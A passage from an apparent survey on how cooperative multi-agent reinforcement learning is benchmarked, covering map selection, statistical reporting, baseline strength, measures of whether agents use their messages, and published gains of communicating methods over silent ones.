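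The argument doesn't show that the ratio should be ten, and the choice of ratio can change which method wins. In Yu and colleagues' study, QMIX led MAPPO on MMM2, but longer training alone put it narrowly behind. Plotting performance against both steps and computing time would let readers decide how to weigh the two. The problem doesn't arise when a communicating method is compared with a non-communicating control built on the same learner, because both get the same budget.

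### Which maps?

SMAC has 23 maps and no agreed subset, so every paper makes its own selection, often after seeing the results. Gorsane and colleagues, whose meta-analysis covers 75 cooperative papers from 2016 to 2022, showed how this choice can affect results. They reanalysed the original data published by SMAC's creators, with five runs each of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. On all 14 maps, QMIX performed better and learned faster than the other three.

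They then kept only six maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_5z, 2s_vs_1sc and bane_vs_bane. They classed two as easy, two as medium and two as hard, and considered both this mix and the number of maps common in the literature. On this subset QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

Gorsane and colleagues' reanalysis shows that a normal-looking selection of six maps can remove QMIX's lead. It presents only one of the 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14, however, so it doesn't show how often a selection would do this. Part of the change may also come from lost precision, since six maps with five runs each give 30 scores per algorithm instead of 70. But lost precision can't explain why VDN became the faster learner.

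A paper on communication can legitimately select maps, because messages can't help where nothing useful is hidden. Readers can tell this apart from cherry-picking if researchers fix the criterion before seeing the scores, or report the remaining maps in an appendix. Dropping maps that everyone solves is also reasonable. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best win rates on most of the 14 most popular maps were at or near 100%, and Singh and colleagues found that papers from 2022 used the easy maps less. Testing on few environments has lasted longer. In 2025, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* still described SMAC and football as the main test beds for cooperative methods.

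The choice of rivals can also change how scores from different tasks combine. To average over tasks, Papoudakis and colleagues and the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues both rescale returns:

normalised score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

Min-max normalised scores depend on which algorithms are compared, because the lowest and highest returns come from those algorithms. On Tag, with all nine algorithms included, COMA has the lowest mean return (8.7) and QMIX the highest (31.2), so MAPPO's return of 18.5 becomes a score of 0.44. Without COMA and MADDPG, the lowest return is IA2C's 17.4, and MAPPO's score falls to 0.08 although its return is unchanged. Adding a very weak baseline therefore makes middling methods look closer to the best one. Fixed reference points, such as random play and a full-observation ceiling, avoid this.

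### What five runs can show

Suppose a new communicating method and a silent baseline each have five training runs on one map, with these win rates in percent:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 79 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| Baseline | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 12 | 64 |

The new method's 11-point lead comes entirely from one failed baseline run. Without that run, the baseline would average 77. Reporting only the means would make this look like a clear win for the new method.

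The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five runs, this usually means dropping the worst and best runs, which leaves averages of 75 for the new method and (78 + 76 + 74)/3 = 76 for the baseline. The IQM is a compromise between the ordinary mean and the median. Gorsane and colleagues, who take the measure from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), explain that outliers dominate the mean, while the median varies more from one set of runs to the next.

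The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other, counting a tie as half a win. Of the 25 pairs of runs in the example, the new method wins 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the probability is 0.44. With several tasks, researchers compute this for each task and average the results.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result would change with other runs. The procedure draws five runs at random from the new method's five, allowing repeats, does the same for the baseline, and records the difference in means. The middle 95% of the differences from thousands of repetitions form the interval, which here runs from about −4 to about 37 points. It is wide because the number of times the failed run appears varies from draw to draw. That run is missing from 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the draws, and in most of those the baseline is ahead.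 Since the interval includes zero, the 11-point lead is not reliable.

If the baseline fails in one run out of five and the new method never fails, the new method is better in a way that the IQM ignores. But five runs cannot show that a method never fails, because one that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of showing no failures in five runs and an 11% chance in ten. Bootstrapping does not help, because it only resamples the existing runs and so treats a method with no observed failures as one that never fails.

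Papoudakis and colleagues compared MAA2C and QMIX on Tag with five seeds. MAA2C averaged 20.0 and QMIX 31.2, but MAA2C's runs varied so much that the difference was not significant at the 5% level in a t-test. Such a result is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

Researchers can gain precision without more runs by pooling several tasks. A stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each task, so every task keeps its weight, and then computes the IQM of all the normalised scores together. With five runs on each of 14 maps, the IQM averages about the middle half of 70 scores.

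Pooling scores across tasks with the interquartile mean (IQM) can hide the gain from communication. Suppose two of ten tasks need messages. A silent method scores 0 on those two and 0.8 on the other eight, while a communicating method scores 0.8 on all ten. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it discards the silent method's zeros and gives both methods 0.8. The ordinary means are 0.64 and 0.80, and the probability of improvement, with ties counted as half, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. Papers therefore need to report results for each task alongside the pooled figure.

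Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the 75 papers they reviewed contained no measure of uncertainty, so readers had little basis for judging how reliable the results were. Others gave a standard deviation, a confidence interval or an interquartile range, with no common standard. Many did not state how often the agents were evaluated or over how many episodes. Agarwal and Castro (2021) warn in *RLiable* that such habits across reinforcement learning may give a false sense of fast progress.

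### A standard protocol

Gorsane and colleagues propose a default procedure to close these gaps:

- Train off-policy methods for 2 million steps and on-policy methods for 20 million, with ten independent runs of each method on each task.
- Every 10,000 steps, evaluate the agents over 32 episodes, and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval, along with any score specific to the environment, such as the win rate.
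- After training, take the best joint policy found and test it again over 320 new episodes.
- Combine tasks with the IQM, stratified bootstrap intervals and the probability of improvement.
- Tune all baselines with the same computing budget, and publish the settings, code and raw scores.

The new test over 320 episodes removes the luck that inflates the highest point of a learning curve. It is also more precise, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a team that wins 80% of its battles, compared with about 7 for a test over 32 episodes.

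The weakest part of the protocol from Gorsane and colleagues is the training length. They chose 2 million steps because it was the most common value and keeps SMAC experiments manageable, and they admit that it reflects the benchmark's early years. On the hardest maps, the best published scores for QMIX took 10 million steps, so the default can leave a baseline undertrained. Gorsane and colleagues also want environment designers, rather than researchers proposing new methods, to choose the minimum set of tasks, which would remove most of the freedom to pick maps.

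### When simple baselines catch up

The clearest sign that weak baselines can mislead a whole field comes from offline learning, where agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded games. Formanek and colleagues examined five papers from leading venues that each presented a new offline method for teams of agents.

All five papers compared their method with "multi-agent CQL". CQL, or conservative Q-learning, is a single-agent method that keeps value estimates low for actions missing from the data, and there is no standard way to extend it to a team. Some papers built it on a form of value decomposition and another on MADDPG, and most did not release full code for it. Formanek and colleagues tested two versions that could both be called multi-agent CQL. MADDPG with CQL did better than QMIX with CQL on the SMAC map 8m but worse on 5m_vs_6m. A reported win over "multi-agent CQL" is therefore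 hard to interpret without the code.

The papers also chose different tasks. Formanek and colleagues list 12 SMAC maps across the five papers. None appears in all five, and the most common, 2s3z, appears in four. The length of training could also change which method did better. On 8m, QMIX with CQL was ahead of behaviour cloning (which only imitates the recorded actions) after 25,000 updates but behind it after 50,000.

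Formanek and colleagues tested the published claims by training their own simple baselines on the original papers' data and comparing them with the published scores. For discrete actions they used behaviour cloning and independent Q-learning with CQL, neither of which uses value decomposition or the global state. For continuous actions they used independent learners with an imitation term, and MADDPG with CQL. They ran ten seeds and kept the settings fixed within each environment. On 35 of the 47 datasets, the better of their two baselines matched or beat the best published result.

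The figure needs some caution because taking the better of two baselines on each dataset gives them an advantage, and matches appear to include cases where the scores were not statistically distinguishable. The published scores came from other code, mostly with five seeds. A further 70 datasets from the same papers were unavailable because of broken links, failed downloads or unreleased data. Still, many published methods should have beaten such simple baselines by a wide margin, and most did not. Several earlier papers also reported poor scores for MADDPG with CQL, but a careful implementation was competitive on continuous-control tasks, where it doesn't need the Gumbel-Softmax.

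### Has practice improved?

Singh and colleagues added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the database of Gorsane and colleagues. The share of papers that state how many evaluation runs they used fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and 20% of the new papers did not say how they combined scores across runs. The share of papers without any measure of spread seems to have hardly changed, from 33.8% before to 31% after. Singh and colleagues' wording of these two figures is ambiguous, but the first agrees with the third of papers that Gorsane and colleagues found without such a measure.

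The choice of baselines changed more. None of the new papers used COMA. MAPPO appeared in 16.1% of them, which is low for an algorithm that had matched QMIX a year earlier. Independent learners also became rarer, which Singh and colleagues regret because they are useful for judging what a more complex method adds. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely between papers, except on easy maps.

A later audit put numbers on that variation. *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the methods of medical meta-analysis to SMAC results published from 2019 to 2024. It pools win rates after 2 million steps for IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and QTRAN on five maps, which makes 25 combinations of algorithm and map. For each combination it estimates I², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between studies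 rather than from chance differences between runs:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ² is the variance between studies and v is the typical variance due to sampling. In 17 of the 25 combinations, I² was at least 80%, which by the formula means that τ is at least twice the typical sampling error. For most combinations, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall was wide, so a paper can follow accepted practice and still report a score far above or below the average.

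The audit included only papers that reported their seeds and some measure of spread, and that ran SMAC's code unmodified. It therefore left out the papers with the poorest reporting, so the true variation across the literature may be larger. Publication year explained part of the variation, which is consistent with gradual changes in software and default settings. Running more seeds within one paper would reduce v but not τ, so a narrow interval around a baseline's score shows only how reliable that score is under one team's code and settings.

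## How can one tell whether agents use their messages and coordinate?

Even a reliably higher return does not show how a team achieved it. Suppose agent B in the coin game has a hint that is right 90% of the time. With method X, B learns to follow the hint and ignore A's messages, so the team scores 0.90. With method Y, B learns to ignore the hint and follow A's messages, which are right only 85% of the time, so the team scores 0.85. X has the higher return even though only Y's agents communicate.

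*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) discusses when return is good evidence of communication. In a guessing game where agents can only send and receive messages, a higher return probably means better communication, because little else could have improved. When agents also act in an environment, a rise in return after adding a channel to the same algorithm still suggests that they use the channel, provided the control without one learned properly. A difference in return between two algorithms is much weaker evidence, because one may have learned better actions.

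An unchanged return does not prove that agents ignore their messages either, since they may be using the messages instead of a convention, as in the doors game.

### Signalling, listening and how to measure them

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two communication behaviours. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from a teammate makes it act differently than an empty message would. Almost any pair of agents with a channel meets these definitions to some degree, so measuring the degree is more useful. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) uses a stricter measure of listening, which counts how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action.

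Speaker consistency (SC) measures signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then takes a. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version scaled from 0 to 1, and Lowe and colleagues use the unscaled form above.

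Instantaneous coordination (IC), also from Jaques and colleagues, uses the same formula but replaces the sender's action with the receiver's next action. It is meant to measure listening.

The causal influence of communication (CIC), which Lowe and colleagues propose, measures listening by intervention. In each round, the researcher feeds the receiver every possible message in turn, leaves everything else unchanged, and records the probability p(a | m) that it takes each action. Then

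CIC = average over rounds of Σₐ Σₘ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

where p(a) = Σₘ p(m) p(a | m). SC, IC and the information diagnostics of Tessera and colleagues only observe what agents do, whereas CIC changes the message and checks whether the action changes too.

Lowe and colleagues take the weights p(m) from the sender's policy in that round. If the sender would always send the same message in that situation, that message has weight 1, and the formula gives zero even if the receiver follows every message. The example below avoids this by giving all messages equal weight.

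Suppose agent A sees a fair coin. On heads it sends message 1 and takes action 1, and on tails it sends message 2 and takes action 2. Each of these pairs occurs in half the rounds, so

SC = 2 × 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 1 bit

which is the most that two actions allow. (If A's action matched its message only 90% of the time, SC would be 0.53 bits.) Agent B takes action 1 with probability 0.7 whichever message it receives. Then p(a | m) = p(a) for both messages and both actions, every logarithm is log 1 = 0, and CIC is 0. A announces its actions perfectly, and B makes no use of the announcements.

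Changing B's behaviour while A stays the same shows how IC and CIC differ:

| What B does | IC (bits) | CIC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes action 1 with probability 0.7, whatever the message | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the coin itself, acts on it and ignores the message | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the message | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the message or does the opposite, as a private 50–50 cue dictates | 0 | 1 |

When B can also see the coin, its action matches A's message because both follow the coin, so IC is high even though B does not listen. Lowe and colleagues list a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is sufficient only if the sender and receiver do not act on shared information. When B's response to the message depends on a private cue, B listens in every round, but each message precedes each action equally often, so IC is zero. Lowe and colleagues give a similar case, in which the receiver's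 best response to a truthful message depends on payoffs that change every round. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also warns that IC misses reactions that depend on context.

### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games with a communication channel. In each round, two agents saw both agents' payoff tables, sent each other one message in turn, and then chose actions simultaneously. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 possible actions and 4, 6 or 10 possible messages. Each learned from its own payoff, so their interests only partly overlapped.

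With the same payoffs every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When there was some common interest, they settled on one action each. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs every round, which made the other agent harder to predict, and the agents appeared to start communicating. In the smallest game SC was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and one agent clearly seemed to signal its next action. (These values use natural logarithms, so the maximum for two actions is 0.69.)

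To find out whether the messages mattered, they repeated the training with one thing changed at a time. The table shows the resulting SC.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent receives random messages instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The layer that writes messages is never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
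| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency (SC) was just as high when random messages replaced the real ones, so the agents cannot have learned to signal because it helped. Average rewards also hardly differed. In the smallest game, they were 1.43 in normal runs and 1.42 with random messages. The causal influence of communication (CIC) was within 2% of its no-effect value in 89% of test games with two actions and in over 97% of those with four or eight. The lowest possible value in the published CIC results is the logarithm of the number of messages, although the formula's minimum is zero. The average of 1.408 in the smallest game is therefore only 0.022 above the no-effect value of 1.386.

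The correlation between messages and actions came from the network's design. Each agent used the same hidden layers for its action and its message, with a separate output layer for each. For the agent to choose actions well, the last hidden layer has to separate the situations that call for different actions. A message output layer that reads those features will tend to produce different messages for different actions, even if its weights are random. When actions and messages had separate networks, the correlation almost disappeared and the reward stayed the same.

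Lowe and colleagues also asked why the agents did not use this accidental information. They trained small networks to predict the other agent's action, and the networks did about as well without that agent's message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained what the message revealed.

This is evidence that agents can signal without listening, but not that they commonly do. The agents had little private information to share and partly competing interests, so they had less reason to listen than a team with a shared reward and private information. But the mechanism does not depend on those features, and Lowe and colleagues expect that it could occur wherever the same network layers produce both messages and actions, as is usual in this field. In CommNet, the message is the hidden state from which the agent chooses its action, so CommNet-style agents are almost guaranteed high signalling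 scores, whether or not their teammates listen.

If all the weights that connect incoming messages to the receiver's first layer are zero, no message can affect the receiver. Nonzero weights don't prove that it uses the messages, since in these games they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs.

### What a measure of listening can miss

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that only a high causal influence of communication (CIC) is both necessary and sufficient for listening. That is reasonable for one-round games, but CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. If agent A tells agent B at step 1 which corridor to take at step 4, B's next action may not change, and CIC for that message would be zero even if B later follows it. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and comparing the receiver's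 behaviour over several steps, but leave this to later work.

Averaging can also hide rare listening. Jaques and colleagues trained five agents in two games about sharing apples, Cleanup and Harvest, and gave each agent a bonus when its message changed what others did. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Coordination between messages and actions was high in those moments, but not over whole episodes. A low average score can therefore come from agents that never listen or from agents that listen only when a message is relevant.

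Because the bonus rewards influence during training, a high influence score is no longer independent evidence that messages are useful. That evidence has to come from return, and here it did. Agents with the bonus earned a total of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for plain learners.

Listening can also leave performance unchanged or harm it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested teams of small language models in which one agent passes its internal state, rather than text, to the agent that answers. They compared four conditions: no message, the real message, a message the sender produced for a different problem, and a message the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation.

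On 100 grade-school maths problems, the real message lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. This small change was the sum of two larger effects that nearly cancelled. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the real one raised accuracy by 5.17. On 60 competition problems, the real message raised accuracy by 15.00 points, but a message about a different problem raised it by 8.33, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. The samples are small, and the effects on the grade-school problems changed sign with a larger model, so the method of comparison is more useful than the particular numbers.

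CIC, like shuffling messages after training, measures only what a trained team relies on. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) notes this limit for its own shuffled messages.

Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by how much reward increases when communication is switched on. It defines "speaker consistency" as the similarity between an agent's messages when the same kind of event occurs, without using the agent's actions or mutual information. Its most direct evidence of listening is a single episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and a teammate that cannot see turns towards the prey at the next step.

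### Equal returns, unequal coordination

As with communication, return alone doesn't show whether agents coordinate, because teams can earn the same return in different ways. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick them too fast. Jaques and colleagues found that the group's total reward became very high when one agent failed to learn to collect apples, because one fewer agent was depleting them. They excluded those runs.

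*Coordination Matters* studies the problem in a task-allocation testbed called STAT. Agents pick tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out, and cannot switch tasks once committed. If several agents pick the same task at once, the closest keeps it and the others must stand idle for one step. The study counts each such task as an assignment conflict and each idled agent as a case of forced idleness, and divides both counts by the number of decision points. Every agent sees the whole state, so hidden information is not a factor.

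Nine algorithms, including IQL, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO, were trained with five seeds each on versions of the task with 3 to 9 agents and 6 to 100 tasks. Eight of them ran on all nine versions, but a central learner with a value for every joint action was feasible on only three. Those three versions each have 36 pairs of algorithms to compare and the other six each have 28, for a total of 276.

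In 121 of the 276 pairs, the mean returns were within 1% of each other. Among those pairs, 38 (31%) differed at least twofold in forced idleness and 31 (26%) in conflicts. With five agents and 100 tasks, for example, IQL's mean return was 6,106 and MAA2C's was 6,090, a difference of 0.3%. But IQL's agents lost 0.154 turns per decision point to forced idleness, while MAA2C's lost 0.017, about a ninth as many.

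The share of pairs with hidden differences is a rough figure because the 276 pairs are not independent. Each algorithm's runs enter up to eight comparisons per version, and MAPPO and IPPO have identical results on seven of the nine versions, probably because both receive the same information when every agent sees everything. Those seven pairs count as similar in return but cannot differ in conflicts.

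IQL's conflicts do not noticeably lower its return because, under this testbed's rules, they waste little of the team's time. Each decision point assigns at least one task, so an episode with 100 tasks has at most 100 decision points, and IQL's forced idleness adds up to at most about 15 lost turns. The episode lasts about 490 steps, which gives five agents roughly 2,460 turns, so the conflicts waste at most about 0.6% of them.

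The researchers also retrained three algorithms with a penalty of 1 for every agent that lost a conflict, on a version with five agents and 12 tasks. Conflicts fell by 22% for FDQN (a central learner with a more compact output), 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL. Task return, which excludes the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Training can therefore change how agents coordinate without visibly affecting return, which fits the estimate that conflicts reduce return only slightly here.

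Agents can also get similar returns despite differences that do affect performance. In a foraging task with two agents, MAPPO's return was 0.984 and IQL's was 0.994. But MAPPO's attempts to collect food failed 53% of the time, compared with 19% for IQL, and IQL collected food 16% faster. Both returns were too close to the maximum of 1 to reflect the difference in speed.

### When fewer conflicts mean less work

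Process measures mislead as easily as return if read alone. The clearest case in *Coordination Matters* is the small warehouse with four robots, where MAPPO's team delivered 0.12 shelves per episode and IPPO's delivered 2.71. Judged only by blocked moves, MAPPO would look much better coordinated. Its robots had 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, compared with 2.3% for IPPO's, but robots that hardly ever carry a shelf through the aisles rarely get in each other's way.

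Another measure from the same runs, steps per delivery, made MAPPO look about three times as fast as IPPO, with an average of 42 steps against 132. The software records 0 steps per delivery for an episode with no deliveries, so MAPPO's failures lowered its average. Dividing the 500 steps of an episode by the average number of deliveries gives about 4,200 steps per delivery for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO.

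This untuned MAPPO had probably not learned the warehouse tasks properly. On the tiny warehouse with four robots, it scored 4.7, less than a tenth of MAPPO's score in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. The example therefore serves as a warning about the measures rather than a finding about MAPPO.

### Is return what the team is for?

Return is largely enough for ranking algorithms on a fixed task, because a team exists to earn return. If two teams earn the same return, their conflicts or unread messages matter little, and if conflicts do matter for the task, the designer should penalize them in the reward. The results from STAT support this, since IQL's extra conflicts waste well under 1% of the team's time.

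When a paper credits its gain to communication, return alone cannot establish that claim, as method X in the coin game shows. Causal influence of communication (CIC) tests whether receivers respond to messages, and comparison with a silent control trained from scratch tests whether the team earns more because of them.

Equal returns are especially weak evidence of equal coordination when conditions will change. In STAT, a built-in rule settles each conflict, so the conflict wastes only one step. Without that rule, two robots might drive to the same distant task and waste a whole journey, and IQL's team would then lose far more than MAA2C's. This risk can be seen in the teams' conflict rates but not in their equal returns.

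Pairing agents with new partners is the best-documented test. Cope and Schoots trained agents on a game in which a teacher and a student see three items one after another while the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then sees one of the items again and sends a final symbol, from which the student must identify the item. Six agents, each trained with a copy of itself, all reached perfect scores. When they were paired with one another, accuracy fell to 0.39, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. Each agent had memorised a private code during training and ignored the code its partner was teaching.

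The problem showed up when the student was tested alone, with a scripted teacher that used a random code. The student scored 0 for following that code. After agents were retrained with the symbols shuffled in every episode, students scored 1 on this test, and accuracy with strangers rose to 0.96. Accuracy with strangers is itself a return, so researchers should measure return with strangers when they can. The separate test needs no strangers and identifies the missing skill. But no single measure was enough. With a different kind of training noise set to its maximum, teacher and student both followed random codes perfectly, yet accuracy with strangers was only 0.49, because the agents had not learned to create distinct codes of their own.

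Human oversight is the other case. Lowe and colleagues argue that people who monitor agents need to understand why the agents act as they do, so they can detect faults and decide how far to trust them. Signalling has some value for this purpose even if no teammate listens, because an overseer can use the messages to predict the next action. However, an overseer would need to keep checking a correlation between messages and actions that arises by accident from shared layers, because it may vanish when someone retrains the agents or changes the network, as it did when Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate layers.

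Researchers must also choose which process measures to use. *Coordination Matters* uses different measures for each of its three environments and acknowledges that selecting them takes judgement. A team whose method does not lead on return could look through a dozen such measures until it finds one where the method does. As with choosing maps, the safeguard is to fix the measures before seeing the results and to report them next to return and the amount of work completed.

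## How much have communicating methods gained over silent ones?

In published comparisons, the effect of adding messages on a team's success rate has ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 99. The loss and many of the gains come from comparisons with a matched silent control, but the 99-point gain comes from a comparison with QMIX on a task that silent agents could solve completely.

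### Games in which silent agents must guess

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL against a control with no communication channel and one network shared by all agents. They report learning curves averaged over "several" runs, scaled so that 1 is the best average reward achievable with access to the true state. The games are small enough to calculate what a silent team could score and check the control against it.

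In the first game, two agents each see a handwritten digit in red or green, send one bit, and then choose between two actions. Each agent gains or loses 2 points depending on its action, its own colour and whether its partner's digit is odd or even. It also gains or loses 1 point depending on its action, its own digit and its partner's colour. Both parts of the score depend on something only the partner sees, so a silent agent averages about 0 whatever it does. The control stayed at 0, which is the best a silent team can do.

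One bit is enough to earn the highest possible average reward in this game. An agent that knows whether its partner's digit is odd or even earns 2 on average. Also knowing the colour would not raise that average, because the agent would earn 3 half the time and 1 the other half. Agents that send the colour instead earn only 1, so a team can settle on a working code that captures half the possible gain. DIAL did substantially better than RIAL, which kept switching between poor codes.

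In the second game, the agents have five steps to tell each other their digits, one bit at a time, and earn a reward only for a correct guess at the end. Without communicating, an agent guesses correctly one time in ten. The four bits that arrive in time can distinguish 16 values, enough for all ten digits, so a perfect code exists. DIAL found one, but RIAL failed to learn. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* reports a similar result, in which agents that learned to communicate by reinforcement alone did poorly compared with agents that had no channel.

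Communicating methods have less to gain in the third game. Each day, a randomly chosen prisoner enters a room with a light they can switch on or off, and may announce that everyone has visited. The team earns 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if nobody makes one. With three prisoners and six days, everyone has visited by the end in 74% of episodes, so the best possible average is 0.74.

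Without using the light, a prisoner can still count the days and their own visits. If only the prisoner in the room on day six ever makes the announcement, and only after at most two earlier visits, the team earns 128/243 ≈ 0.53 on average, which is 71% of the maximum. The light can therefore add at most 29% of the maximum, even if a communicating method beats a trained silent control by more than that.

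With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both reached the optimum within 5,000 episodes and clearly beat the silent control. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did not beat the control. That comparison is not matched, because the silent agents shared a network.

### Traffic junctions and the choice of reward

In their IC3Net experiments, Singh and colleagues made the traffic junction harder by preventing the cars from seeing one another. They trained silent and communicating teams with the same LSTM network and tuned the learning rate. They trained each kind of team with a shared reward and, separately, with individual rewards. The communicating team is called CommNet when trained with the shared reward and IC3Net when trained with individual rewards.

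The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The last three tasks use an older StarCraft game than SMAC does. In the exploration tasks, ten units look for one enemy on a 50 × 50 or 75 × 75 map, and in the combat task, ten Marines must find and defeat three Zealots.

| Task | Team reward, silent | Team reward, messages | Individual reward, silent | Individual reward, messages |
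|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, easy | 30.2 | 93.0 | 29.8 | 93.0 |
| Junction, medium | 3.4 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 89.3 |
| Junction, hard | 47.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 72.4 |
| Exploration, smaller map | 18.0 | 9.2 | 35.4 | 64.2 |
| Exploration, larger map | 1.0 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| Combat | 51.8 | 88.0 | 74.6 | 87.4 |

On the easy junction, messages add 63 points with either reward. On the hard junction, they add 3 points with the team reward and 37 with individual rewards. The gate stays open in all the junction runs, so it cannot explain the difference on the hard junction. Singh and colleagues attribute that difference to credit assignment, because a car that shares one reward with up to 19 others learns little about how its own actions affected that reward.

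Silent teams did better on the hard junction than on the medium one, probably because cars arrive less often there. *MUTE* lists arrival probabilities of 0.02 to 0.05 per step for the hard level and 0.05 to 0.2 for the medium level. With fewer cars arriving, there are fewer chance collisions for messages to prevent.

The combat task shows why a communicating method should be compared with the best silent team as well as with its own silent control. CommNet beat its silent control by 36 points, but it beat the best silent team, whose agents had individual rewards and won 74.6% of their battles, by only 13. The smaller lead is closer to how much communication helps in the task, because the 36-point gap measures what messages add to CommNet's own learner.

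On the smaller exploration map, CommNet did worse than its silent control. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tended to gather at one point and set off together, which slows the search. IC3Net's 29-point gain on this map is probably real, although its results varied by ±17.7. Its 8-point gain on the larger map is not reliable, because the results there varied by ±15.2.

A predator-prey task gave the same pattern as the junctions. On a 10 × 10 grid, messages cut the average search from about 28 steps to 13 with either individual or team rewards. On a 20 × 20 grid with ten predators, they cut it from 75.0 to 52.4 steps with individual rewards, but only from 77.4 to 76.5 with the team reward.

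Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, repeated the easy junction with their own code, a different recurrent layer and a different optimiser. Over five runs, their silent team succeeded in 30.27% of episodes and their communicating team in 97.04%. Few results in this literature have been reproduced this closely. Three sets of runs have now given silent success rates within half a percentage point of one another, so poor training is an unlikely explanation for the low rate, although all three could have missed the same better policy.

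The gain shrinks when the channel is limited. Weil and colleagues also tested a channel with 512 slots in which overlapping messages are lost. Agents that sent 32-bit messages succeeded in 87% of episodes, and agents that sent 128-bit messages succeeded in 65%, because more of their messages collided. The gain over silence fell from 67 percentage points to 57 with the shorter messages and 34 with the longer ones.

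The same researchers built a task with both a floor and a ceiling, in which four agents each see a quarter of a handwritten digit, send one message, and then name the digit. Silent agents were right 82% of the time, agents with an unlimited channel 97%, and a single agent that saw the whole digit 99%. Measured by return, the unlimited channel closed (0.94 − 0.633) / (0.979 − 0.633) ≈ 89% of the gap between the silent agents and the single agent. A channel of eight slots closed 57%.

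One of their ablations also shows that agents may still communicate in a silent control that only blanks the content of messages. The agents could choose the length of each message as well as its content. When the researchers replaced all the content with zeros but let the agents keep choosing lengths, the team did better than one that sent real content in messages of random length, because the length itself had become a code.

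### NDQ on the StarCraft communication maps

Wang and colleagues used their six harder SMAC maps, where agents can see only 2 units away, to compare NDQ with QMIX, TarMAC and a version of QMIX with TarMAC's attention. They used five seeds and 20 million training steps, and showed the results as learning curves.

NDQ did better than QMIX, most clearly on the three maps where chance plays the largest part, including the one where only the Overseer knows where the enemies are. QMIX is close to a matched control because NDQ uses its code and default settings, adding only the layers that handle messages and an extra training objective. Neither method had the tuned settings that later raised QMIX's scores so much on ordinary SMAC maps, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

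QMIX with TarMAC's attention also communicates and uses the same learning rule as NDQ, but it did much worse, so the messages alone don't explain NDQ's lead. TarMAC itself did poorly on these maps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its lack of a method for assigning credit among the agents.

After training, NDQ could drop 80% of its messages with little effect on win rates. Most of the dropped messages already carried almost no information because of NDQ's penalty on messages. On the map with one Overseer and two Roaches, each of the three agents sends three numbers to each teammate, or 18 in all per step. Keeping 20% leaves fewer than four numbers, which is still enough for the Overseer to send one or two to each Roach.

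Win rates fell sharply when Wang and colleagues removed the few messages the trained team still sent, so the team relied on them. The lower scores of QMIX, which doesn't communicate, are better evidence that the messages added something.

### M2I2, DRMAC and the weak silent rival

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to reconstruct the global state and predict their teammates' actions from partly masked messages. The paper compares this method with silent QMIX and four communicating methods over five seeds. The four include MAIC, whose agents tailor messages to each receiver, and SMS, which estimates the value of each message and sends it only to teammates who need it.

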